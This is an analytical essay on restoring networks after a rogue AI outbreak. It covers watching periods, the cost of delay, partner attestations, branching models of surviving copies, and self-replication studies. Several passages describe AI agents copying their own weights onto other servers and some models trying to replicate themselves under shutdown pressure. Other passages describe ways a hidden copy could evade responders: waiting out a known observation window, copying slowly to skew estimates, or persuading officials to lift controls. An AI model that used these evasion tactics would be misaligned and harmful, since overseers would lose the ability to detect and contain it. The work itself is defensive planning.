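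Operators also had to find out which parts of the grid had power. Walter Weiss, who ran RADICS, explains in DARPA's *Technologies to Rapidly Restore the Electrical Grid after Cyberattack Come Online* (2021) that an attacker could make a dead substation appear to be working, so nobody would think to restore it. The organisers put three inflatable dancing figures, powered by electric fans, above Building 257 so that anyone could see whether the building had electricity.

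Some of the research tools applied the same idea. One sensor measured the radio signals that a grid controller gives off and compared them with the pattern its normal software produces, so it could check the controller without relying on the controller's own reports. The sensor was too fragile and imprecise in its first exercise, but in the last one it supplied alerts to the teams. RADICS researchers also built separate emergency networks so that responders could talk without using the compromised one.

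DARPA held seven exercises between 2017 and October 2020. By the last, the exercise included three electricity companies, and volunteers from real utilities and the National Guard operated the tools, which had previously needed their inventors to run them. DARPA concludes that the tools can detect threats on a grid. However, it was judging its own programme, and its account omits detection rates and whether the teams met the seven-day goal.

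DARPA also lists two unsolved problems. Grid devices had no built-in way to extract evidence of an intrusion, and operators who lost their control computers had to spend days or weeks building models of the grid by hand. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a prototype that could build such models in minutes on a laptop.

However, operators can do a lot without computers. A joint study by the US energy regulator and the industry's reliability body (FERC, 2017) found that every company taking part could carry out its restoration plan without its computer control systems, though it would take longer, especially in the later stages, which need more coordination. After a cyberattack in December 2015, Ukrainian companies restored power within hours by sending workers to operate equipment manually. So if the grid itself is undamaged, some power can return before anyone has cleaned the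 control computers, which removes one of the strongest reasons to reconnect them quickly.

Restarting a power grid is an imperfect comparison for reconnecting computer networks, because a failed step may be harder to notice on a network. When grid operators add too much demand, the generator slows within seconds, but a machine with a remnant of a rogue AI may work perfectly for months.

### What a quiet watching period proves

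Suppose a team has reconnected n machines and the AI has returned to none of them. If each machine independently has a probability p of reinfection during the watching period, the chance that all of them stay quiet is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still gives this result at least a 5% chance is the 95% upper bound:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ n

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With 300 quiet machines, the bound is 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but the team can't rule out 1% with this evidence. In a network of 10,000 machines, that rate would mean about 100 reinfections. To lower the bound to one in 10,000, the team would need 30,000 quiet machines.

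The rule works only if a remnant would reveal itself during the watching period. If only a fraction f of remnants would act and trigger an alert in that time, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (n × f). If waiting times follow the same halving pattern as the formula for choosing backups, with a median of 30 days, a 14-day watching period would catch about 28% of remnants, and the bound for 300 quiet machines would be 3.6%. If the AI waits for a sign that cannot appear on an isolated network, f is zero and the watching period gives no evidence about whether such a remnant is present.

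The machines must also be independent. If engineers built all 300 from one image with a hidden fault, the AI could return to all of them once it found that fault. In the extreme case, where every machine would fail or none would, 300 machines provide no more evidence than one.

| 300 quiet machines | Highest reinfection rate the evidence allows |
|---|---|
| Independent, and every remnant would act in time | 1% |
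| Independent, and half of the remnants would act in time | 2% |
| Independent, and one in ten would act in time | 10% |
| Built from five images, each either safe or faulty throughout | 45% |
| Built from one image that is either safe or faulty throughout | 95% |
| No remnant would act in time | No limit |

A team can improve on these figures without waiting longer by building the first groups from several independent sources, so that one hidden fault doesn't affect them all. It should also keep watching machines after admitting them, since the first group will have been watched for months by the time the last one joins. Keeping the length of the observation period secret may help a little, because an AI that knows the team watches for 14 days can stay inactive until they have passed.

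Each new connection makes earlier monitoring results less informative. A month without suspicious activity on an isolated network shows little about how the machines will behave with internet access, so the monitoring period has to restart when they are connected.

### Whether to wait another day

Even a well-designed watching period leaves some risk, and somebody has to decide when to accept it. Let C be the cost of another day's outage, L the cost of a relapse, and Δp the amount by which another day's work would reduce the probability of relapse. Waiting pays if

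Δp × L > C

If an outage costs $10 billion a day and a relapse would cost $5 trillion, another day of outage is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of relapse by more than 10 ÷ 5,000, or 0.2 percentage points. Both costs are invented. The world produces roughly $300 billion of goods and services a day, so this outage would cost a few per cent of output.

The calculation depends on how quickly the risk falls, not how large it is. Suppose the probability of relapse starts at 10% and halves every ten days while teams search and rebuild. The first day lowers it by about 0.67 percentage points, which easily justifies waiting, but the 19th day lowers it by less than 0.2.

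| Days of waiting | Outage cost | Remaining chance of relapse | Expected relapse cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 10% | $500 billion | $500 billion |
| 18 | $180 billion | 2.9% | $144 billion | $324 billion |
| 30 | $300 billion | 1.25% | $63 billion | $363 billion |
| 60 | $600 billion | 0.16% | $8 billion | $608 billion |

On these assumptions, waiting 60 days is worse than reconnecting immediately. If a relapse would cost $50 trillion, the best wait rises from 18 days to 51. Delay achieves nothing, and Δp is zero, if nobody is searching or repairing anything and the AI is waiting for the network to return.

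The strongest reason for haste is that the cost of an outage rises sharply from $10 billion a day once hospital generators run out of fuel or pharmacies run out of insulin. Gruetzemacher expects the most drastic shutdowns to affect billions of people by disrupting medicine, food and water, and he warns about losing natural gas in cold countries in winter. People who are cold or hungry may also reconnect equipment themselves, without the checks.

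Waiting has an advantage because a team can always reconnect later but may be unable to contain the AI a second time. A second recovery would also begin with exhausted staff, fewer spare machines and backups that might have been made after the AI returned. The cost of a relapse is also the least certain number in the calculation. Even a small chance that it would be far above $5 trillion raises the expected cost and favors a longer wait.

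The team can resolve much of the disagreement by doing the calculation separately for each service, because services differ in how much they could help the AI. The figures below are again invented.

| Service | Cost of another day's outage | Cost of a relapse through it | Fall in risk needed to justify another day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water pumps on an isolated network | $2 billion | $20 billion | 10 points |
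| Hospital records with approved destinations only | $1 billion | $50 billion | 2 points |
| Ordinary office internet access | $3 billion | $1 trillion | 0.3 points |
| Large AI data centres | $0.5 billion | $5 trillion | 0.01 points |

Engineers should reconnect water systems and hospitals early, over limited connections, and large AI data centres last, because a data centre could run many copies of the AI and a pump controller could not run even one. But some hospitals rely on software in those same data centres, so engineers would have to move that software or restart a small part of the data centre under close watch.

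Good manual arrangements make it easier to delay reconnecting. The G7 Cyber Expert Group makes this point about banks, which are under less pressure to reconnect hastily if their customers have a workable alternative. A hospital might use paper records and a runner to carry blood results.

An organisation will tend to reconnect too soon, because it pays for the whole outage but only part of a relapse. Suppose a company loses $1 million a day while disconnected and would lose $50 million if the AI returned. Counting only its own losses, it should wait only while each extra day cuts the risk of the AI returning by more than 2 percentage points. If the AI would then spread and cost other people $5 billion, counting their losses too lowers that threshold to about 0.02 percentage points. Governments may therefore need to set minimum conditions for reconnection and pay some of the outage costs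 of organisations that have to wait.

### Connecting to partners who cleaned differently

A hospital that has finished its own recovery still needs laboratories, suppliers and insurers. Some will have replaced their firmware and credentials, while others will have only run a virus scan. The hospital can't inspect them all, so it has to rely partly on what they tell it.

Banks handle this with an attestation, which here means a statement signed by a person rather than a security chip. SIFMA recommends a signatory who is accountable for security or operations, can discuss the technical details and is well known to the companies that disconnected. An outside security firm may sign instead. The statement covers the cause of the incident, the removal of the intruder, the tests on restored systems and any unfinished work.

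Each partner then decides for itself whether to reconnect. SIFMA advises partners to consider deciding before the full forensic report is ready, because the report takes longer and most companies don't need it to decide. Choosing speed over certainty is sensible when the intruder is a criminal gang. With a rogue AI, the report might reveal a hidden remnant that the signatory didn't know about, so a partner that decides early should allow only a limited connection.

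The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026) describes how a company can reconnect to its partners in stages. The company first exchanges test data with a few selected partners. Banks use low-value payments with the current date, ideally first on a test system and then on the real one outside working hours. If the results are correct, the company adds more partners and returns to normal volumes while everyone monitors the traffic more closely.

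Partners can also restore a link in only one direction or for only one purpose. A hospital could accept test results from a laboratory in a fixed format that allows only certain numbers and codes, while refusing email and remote access. The laboratory might still send false results, but it would have far fewer ways to deliver a program or a copy of the AI.

These frameworks assume that one company has suffered an attack and its partners are healthy. After a global incident, both sides would be recovering, and the few security firms that could vouch for them would be overwhelmed. Even an honest signatory can state only that the systems are clean to the best of the company's knowledge, which is weak assurance against an AI that hides well.

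Countries will have cleaned their systems to different standards too, and one poor clean-up can add more risk than many good ones combined. Suppose ten countries reconnect, each with an independent 1% chance of letting the AI back onto the shared network. The chance that at least one lets it back is just under 10%. If an eleventh country with a 20% chance joins them, the chance rises to about 28%.

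Electricity operators can measure whether two grids match before joining them, but no instrument measures whether a country is free of a rogue AI. Even the standards for describing a clean-up are still developing. SIFMA says that its framework and the British equivalent are now closely aligned. The G7 published separate principles in 2025 to make national responses to cyber incidents more compatible, but these are not regulatory requirements (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). They apply to finance, and most countries and industries have no part in them.

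Gruetzemacher concedes that his framework doesn't discuss international coordination, and says no country could manage an incident spread across many borders without either cooperating with other countries or violating their sovereignty. Governments could make a modest start by agreeing on a minimum standard for which equipment needs new firmware, which credentials to replace and how long to watch before opening a cross-border connection. They could then let inspectors from other countries check a random sample of machines.

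The ten careful countries could also keep the eleventh disconnected. This would protect them for a while, but people in the eleventh country would lose trade and medical supplies, and smuggled disks or private satellite links could still carry a copy of the AI out. Limited connections for food, medicine and payments would do less harm. The ten could meanwhile send engineers, known-good images and spare drives. If this cut the eleventh country's risk from 20% to 2%, the total risk would fall from 28% to about 11%.

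## Whether recovery can succeed if one copy survives

Reconnecting in stages limits the damage from any remnant the cleaning missed, but it can't confirm that the cleaning was complete. The most dangerous remnant is a full copy of the AI. Whether recovery can succeed despite such a copy depends on how likely one is to survive and what it could do once machines are rebuilt and credentials replaced.

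### The chance of missing nothing

Suppose the AI left a remnant on each of 49,000 machines, about as many as Maersk rebuilt, and the miss rate is 1 in 10,000. On average 4.9 remnants will survive. If the misses are independent, the chance that none survives is

(1 − 0.0001)^49,000 ≈ 0.007, or 0.7%

To be 95% sure of leaving no remnants on 49,000 machines, the team would need a miss rate of about 1 in a million. For 100 million machines, it would need about 1 in 2 billion. The requirement is easier to meet if the AI reached few machines. If only 490 of the 49,000 had remnants, a miss rate of 1 in 10,000 would give the same confidence.

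No team could demonstrate a miss rate of 1 in a million, because by the rule of three it would have to inspect 3 million cleaned machines with a perfect method and find nothing on any of them. In theory, a team could reach that rate by combining three checks that each miss 1 remnant in 100, but only if the checks fail for different reasons. Three scanners that run inside the operating system would all miss the same altered drive.

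These figures also leave out machines that nobody cleans. If the owners of one machine in 1,000 never learn of the problem or ignore it, 100,000 of the 100 million machines will still hold whatever the AI put there. Even OpenAI at first missed a checkpoint in its own storage.

Eradication may be impossible from the start if the rogue AI runs on an open-weight model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could install working copies of a model on other machines. In some runs the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face instead of transferring them from its own machine, although nobody had suggested this. Deleting every copy of such a model would mean deleting files that many people hold lawfully. The AI might be rogue only because of a page of instructions and a small program, which are much easier to hide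 than weights.

### When a line of copies dies out

A surviving copy is much less dangerous if it can't multiply. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of new lasting copies that one surviving copy produces. The simplest model that uses R is a branching process, in which each copy independently produces a random number of new ones, averaging R.

If R is below 1, the line of copies always dies out. The average number of copies, counting the first, is

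1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 ÷ (1 − R)

At R = 0.9, one survivor leads to ten copies on average.

If R is above 1, the line can grow without limit, but it can also fail early. A single copy may happen to produce none. Let q be the chance that a line dies out. A line dies out only if every line that starts from its first copy's offspring does so too. If the number of offspring follows a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for independent chance events, then

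q = e^(R × (q − 1))

At R = 1.5 the solution is about 0.42, so a single survivor still dies out 42% of the time. The table also gives the chance for five survivors, about the number in the 49,000-machine example.

| R | Average copies from one survivor | Chance that one survivor's line dies out | Chance that all five lines die out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
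| 1.1 | No limit | 82% | 38% |
| 1.5 | No limit | 42% | 1.3% |
| 2 | No limit | 20% | 0.03% |
| 3 | No limit | 6% | Under 0.0001% |

In this model, lowering R helps more than finding the last few copies. At R = 1.5, finding four of the five surviving copies raises the chance that the AI dies out from about 1% to 42%. Lowering R to 0.9 raises that chance to 100%, even if none of the copies are found.

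### Copies that wait and work together

The model suits an ordinary worm better than an AI. It assumes that copies succeed or fail independently, but copies of one AI have the same skills and weaknesses. If one copy finds a flaw that lets it into most rebuilt machines, the others can probably find it too.

Suppose R is equally likely to be 0.3 everywhere or 1.5 everywhere, depending on whether such a flaw exists. The average is 0.9, and if R were fixed at that value, a single survivor would have no chance of spreading without limit. But if R is 1.5, the survivor has a 58% chance of doing so, which makes the overall chance 29%. A team that estimates R at just under 1 therefore has little assurance that a surviving copy will die out.

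Copies can also cooperate. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, lists failures that can arise when many AI agents interact, including populations of agents that replicate and groups that gain abilities no single agent has. Ten copies that share their findings, as the agents at OpenAI did on their message board, may achieve more than ten times what one copy does, so R could rise as the number of copies grows.

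The model also doesn't account for copies that wait. It assumes that each copy has its offspring and then disappears, but a copy on an archived disk remains there. A 100% chance of dying out therefore means that the spread will stop, though people may still have to find the copies already made. R also changes over time. It might be close to zero in the year after the incident, when everyone is on guard, and rise above 1 five years later, when companies have cut their security budgets. A copy that could wait would have the best chance of spreading if it started then.

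Responders also cannot measure R, the average number of new copies each copy produces, just by counting copies. If they trace an outbreak that has ended and find one original and 20 later copies, each copy produced an average of 20 ÷ 21 new ones, or about 0.95. This average is below 1 for every outbreak that has ended, however fast it grew at first. The early growth is more informative, but it is the period investigators are most likely to have missed.

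### What a copy needs

Storing a copy takes only disk space, but running one takes much more, and a recovery team can withhold or monitor most of the additional resources.

| Need | Rough amount | What a rebuilt system can do |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 119 GB for the largest model that Air and colleagues copied | Search for large unexplained files, though not on private drives |
| Processors | One or two data-centre graphics processors for the models they tested | Register large clusters and check what runs on them |
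| Power | A few hundred watts for each processor | Notice a hidden data centre, but not a single machine |
| Network access | The full weights once, then small messages | Allow approved destinations only, and limit daily traffic |
| Money or stolen accounts | $1 to $8 an hour for rented processors | Check customers' identities, cancel old credentials and question unusual bills |

Controlling processors is probably the best way to stop a large model, because few household computers could run one at a useful speed and companies know roughly where their expensive graphics processors are. Controlling storage is the worst way, because a 500 GB copy of a trillion-parameter model fits on an ordinary portable drive.

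The cost of renting hardware is a weak barrier to a surviving copy. Renting one processor all year at $1 to $2 an hour costs about $9,000 to $18,000, and a stolen company account might cover that for months before anyone questioned the bill. Identity checks are a bigger obstacle, because the AI has to deceive the cloud provider as well as pay it.

Air and colleagues found that making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes on an open connection. With a network limit of 1 GB a day, transferring 119 GB would take four months. Without such a limit, the transfer is hard to pick out, because the agents used several methods to move the weights and companies that work with AI often move large models.

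A machine can be infected even if it can't run the model itself. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) designed a program that could occupy weak devices and send its queries to a model running on a stronger machine. A recovery team facing something similar could start with the stronger machines, which would leave the programs on the weak devices without a model, at least until they reached another.

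According to Gruetzemacher, an AI would need every kind of infrastructure that his containment measures target in order to operate globally, but it might survive in one region with only some kinds. A recovery could therefore prevent a surviving copy from running the world's infrastructure and still fail to remove it from a single building.

Air and colleagues suggest that a large rogue AI could also reduce its computing needs by training a smaller model to imitate it, or by using a different model. This would make it less capable, at least at first, but responders would have to search for weights they had never seen.

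### Evidence that AI systems can copy themselves

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the separate skills an AI would need to copy itself, such as passing identity checks for financial services or buying cloud computing. In December 2025, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave results for 11 of its 20 tests. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at installing themselves on a new machine and keeping access to it.

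AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete all the steps in order and avoid detection. If four steps each had a 60% chance of success and none could be retried, the whole sequence would succeed 13% of the time.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) came to a similar view in February's *International AI Safety Report*, which over 100 experts helped prepare. They wrote that models could not reliably pass the identity checks for cloud computing, and that researchers had shown AI persisting only in certain laboratory settings. In one laboratory study, a model copied files to new servers after being led to believe they were its own weights.

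Two later tests combined the steps. Air and colleagues at Palisade Research gave an agent control of one server and put a deliberately vulnerable server within its reach. To succeed, the agent had to break in, install a model and get the new copy to answer requests. The open-weight Qwen models copied their own weights. The Claude and GPT models had no access to theirs, so they installed a Qwen model instead.

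| Model | Release | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 2 of 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 of 37 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 0 of 47 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Open-weight | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open-weight | 16 of 48 | 33% |

These rates exclude runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused 77 of 124 times, so it succeeded in only 7% of all its runs. The higher rate is more relevant to a rogue AI, which would presumably not refuse.

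The new copies could make further copies, though less often. When Air and colleagues started Qwen3.5-122B from a machine that an earlier agent had set up, it succeeded 9% of the time, and 6% one step further on. They also let Qwen3.6-27B run on ordinary rented servers with a single instruction at the start. It made three copies in a row, moving from Canada to the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. This run shows that such a chain is possible but doesn't measure how often one would succeed.

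The rates give a rough idea of R. If each attempt succeeds 6% of the time, a copy needs about 17 suitable targets to produce one new copy on average. At 33% it needs three. But the agents knew where their target was, and it had the right processors and no defences. Air and colleagues think finding such servers on the internet is likely to be the main obstacle. A recovery that leaves few of them can keep R below 1 even if the model usually succeeds when it finds one.

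Guan and colleagues tested something closer to an outbreak. They released their program on an isolated network of 33 virtual machines, including office computers, servers and small connected devices, where it ran for seven days without help. They repeated this 15 times. On average the program copied itself to 20.4 machines, and it reached up to seven generations, meaning copies of copies.

Single attempts to take over a machine succeeded only 44% of the time. The program still spread because its copies kept returning to machines where others had failed, each trying something slightly different. This is an example of copies that are not independent. The program also read public warnings about flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended, and exploited them in 41 of 67 attempts. Patching old flaws would therefore not be enough if new ones went unpatched for even a few days.

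Guan and colleagues gave every machine at least one flaw and ran no antivirus software or active firewalls. In the main experiment, the copies also shared a central pool of processors. When the program had to install the model itself on a captured machine, it succeeded in about 69% of 32 attempts. The 20.4 machines are therefore an example of what can happen on an unprotected network, whereas a careful recovery would build a protected one.

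Neither test measured R on a defended network. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got through a real company's defences but apparently did not copy themselves, so self-copying and breaching real defences have been seen only separately.

In a more cautious review published this month, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) graded 19 studies on how well they measured what they claimed to measure. They called the evidence for self-replication "speculative" because the two studies they considered had conflicting results. That grade describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of self-replication. The review covers only systems available up to mid-2025, so it can't settle what newer ones can do. Uuk and colleagues also point out that responsible researchers may never be able to test the most dangerous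 abilities realistically, since a realistic test would mean releasing the AI.

An AI that can copy itself won't necessarily try to. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test of whether agents copy themselves elsewhere when an automatic process keeps shutting down their services to free up resources, a setting much like a recovery. Air and colleagues cite Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that over half the models they tested attempted to replicate under operational pressure, but also report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its own tests. The results may differ because some tests pushed the models harder than others. The difference matters less for recovery planning, because a team dealing with an AI that has already spread knows that it copies itself.

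### What Conficker left behind

The Conficker worm shows how long remnants can last. It began to spread among Windows computers in November 2008, a month after Microsoft had fixed the flaw it used, and it infected millions of them. Each day it calculated a list of web addresses where it would look for new instructions. Defenders worked out how it generated the list, and a group of companies and internet authorities took over or blocked the addresses. The infected computers then contacted the defenders instead of the worm's makers.

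The makers eventually abandoned the worm, and there was no second worldwide outbreak. Yet close to a million computers were still infected six years later. Most of their owners had no reason to act because the worm no longer did anything they would notice. If the number of infected machines halved every two years, it would take about 40 years to fall from a million to one.

Defenders suppressed Conficker for years without eradicating it. That is encouraging, but the comparison fails where a rogue AI would be most dangerous. Conficker could not change its own code or look for new flaws, so patching the flaw it exploited kept it from infecting a computer that way. Defenders could also calculate its list of addresses in advance and identify infected machines when they contacted those addresses, whereas a stored copy of an AI might contact nobody.

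Conficker was harder to deal with than a rogue AI in one respect, because it was small enough to run on old office PCs, including ones that nobody maintained. Most of those PCs could store at least part of a large AI model, but few could run one.

### Eradication must be complete

Some argue that reconnecting with any copy left alive just postpones the next outbreak. Gruetzemacher warns against lifting containment early for this reason. If the AI works against its responders, he would keep each emergency measure in place until people have verified that the threat is gone. The branching calculation supports his case, since five surviving copies have about a 99% chance of starting an outbreak that grows without limit if R is 1.5 after reconnection.

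Gruetzemacher's rule depends on verifying that no copy survives, but he places verification outside his framework and accepts that it would be very challenging. Nobody can currently show that no copy exists on any disk in the world. Followed literally, the rule would keep networks down indefinitely while inspectors searched for a copy that might not exist.

It would be more practical for governments to require complete eradication only at sites that could run thousands of copies, and to accept some uncertainty about laptops. To be 95% sure that none of 1,000 large data centres still held a copy, inspectors could miss no more than about one contaminated site in 20,000. That is still extremely strict, but they could at least visit every site, repeat the inspection with different methods and keep doubtful sites switched off.

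This would not satisfy anyone who believes that a copy on a single laptop is enough to make recovery fail. Their best argument is that a capable surviving copy needn't copy itself at first. It could earn or steal money and persuade someone to rent processors for it. Cleaning data centres would not rule this out, so responders would have to watch who uses them afterwards.

### Lasting suppression is enough

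The alternative is to accept that copies may survive and keep R below 1 permanently. Suppose one copy would produce R₀ new ones if every suitable machine were open to it. If defenders close a fraction c of those machines, then R = R₀ × (1 − c), which falls below 1 when

c > 1 − 1 ÷ R₀

Defenders have to close just over two-thirds of the machines if R₀ is 3, and more than 95% if R₀ is 20. Either is far easier than cleaning every machine. But the formula assumes that copies choose targets at random. An AI that could quickly identify the open machines would waste fewer attempts, so defenders would need to close more machines.

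Ordinary security already works this way. Gruetzemacher goes further and calls leaving some containment in place indefinitely a "surefire" way to neutralise the threat. But in his example, where the power is on and the networks are off, he says only that the AI "may" stay contained. A more workable version would allow most network traffic and keep permanent controls on large clusters of processors.

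Time could help either the defenders or a surviving copy. A copy that sits on a disk for five years doesn't improve, while security software does, and the defenders may by then have much stronger AI of their own. But the processors that a copy needs, which are expensive and fairly rare now, might be in ordinary computers by the time somebody finds the disk. Air and colleagues expect the number of machines that could host a copy to grow, because capable models are shrinking and more companies are buying graphics processors.

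Suppression also has to hold every year. If it has a 1% chance of failing in any one year, the chance of at least one failure in 50 years is nearly 40%. To keep that below 5%, the yearly chance has to be about 0.1%. A person could also cause the failure. Air and colleagues treat criminals and governments that deliberately release a self-copying AI as a separate danger, and such groups would have reason to steal a surviving copy of a famous rogue AI.

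Suppression is still the better aim for most of the recovery, because responders can check some of their progress towards it. They can count open machines and test whether their own harmless programs can spread between them, but they can't count copies they haven't found. They would need to keep R well below 1, because an average of 0.9 can hide a serious risk, as in the example of 0.3 and 1.5.

### Neither works against a sufficiently capable AI

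A more pessimistic view is that a capable enough AI would defeat both approaches. It would have prepared for the clean-up before anyone noticed it, for example by splitting its weights among many devices. Because responders would be estimating R, it could copy itself slowly until they stopped looking. It could also persuade people to lift the controls.

Vermeer's doubts about the existing tools, which depend on demanding assumptions, give this view some support. Gruetzemacher's framework also has a category for incidents in which people cannot regain control, however much they sacrifice. He proposes measures to make these incidents less likely, but no response once they happen.

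But Vermeer doesn't think people are helpless. *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards*, by Vermeer and Heitzenrater, argues that even a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human intellect, would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. The two works are compatible because one concerns tools for fighting an AI that has already spread, while this one concerns safeguards that people build in advance.

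An AI can't run without processors or send its weights through a cable faster than the cable can carry them. It also can't guess a strong encryption key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a machine that tried a billion billion of them every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

An intelligent attacker would look for a copy of the key, as the agents at OpenAI did, rather than try every possible key. The limits on such a search make a well-built lock dependable, but they don't ensure that anyone has installed it properly or that nobody will open it.

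Gruetzemacher, Vermeer and Heitzenrater's approach is to block the methods that are certain to work, so that the AI has to rely on ones that might fail or expose it, such as persuasion. One way to do this is to require several people to agree. If the AI had a 20% chance of persuading each of three officials, and they decided independently, it would have only a 0.8% chance of persuading all three. But if it could try this on 100 separate groups of three, it would have about a 55% chance of succeeding at least once. Such rules therefore need to limit the number of attempts and require officials to report any strange request they turn down.

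It is unclear how capable a surviving AI would be. Bengio and colleagues note that some experts consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch them first. If people had already contained the AI once, it would have shown some limits, unless it had let them contain it.

A recovery team can't resolve this disagreement and doesn't need to before it starts work. If the AI can defeat every measure, the choice between eradication and suppression makes no difference, so the team should choose as though its work might succeed. The pessimistic view is still a reason to install controls that software can't override, and a rebuild is a good time to do so. Gruetzemacher suggests physical switches that can quickly shut down large power plants, with two people needed to restart them, and robots that stop working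 unless people regularly renew their permission. Each would cost more to add to a working system than to install during a rebuild.
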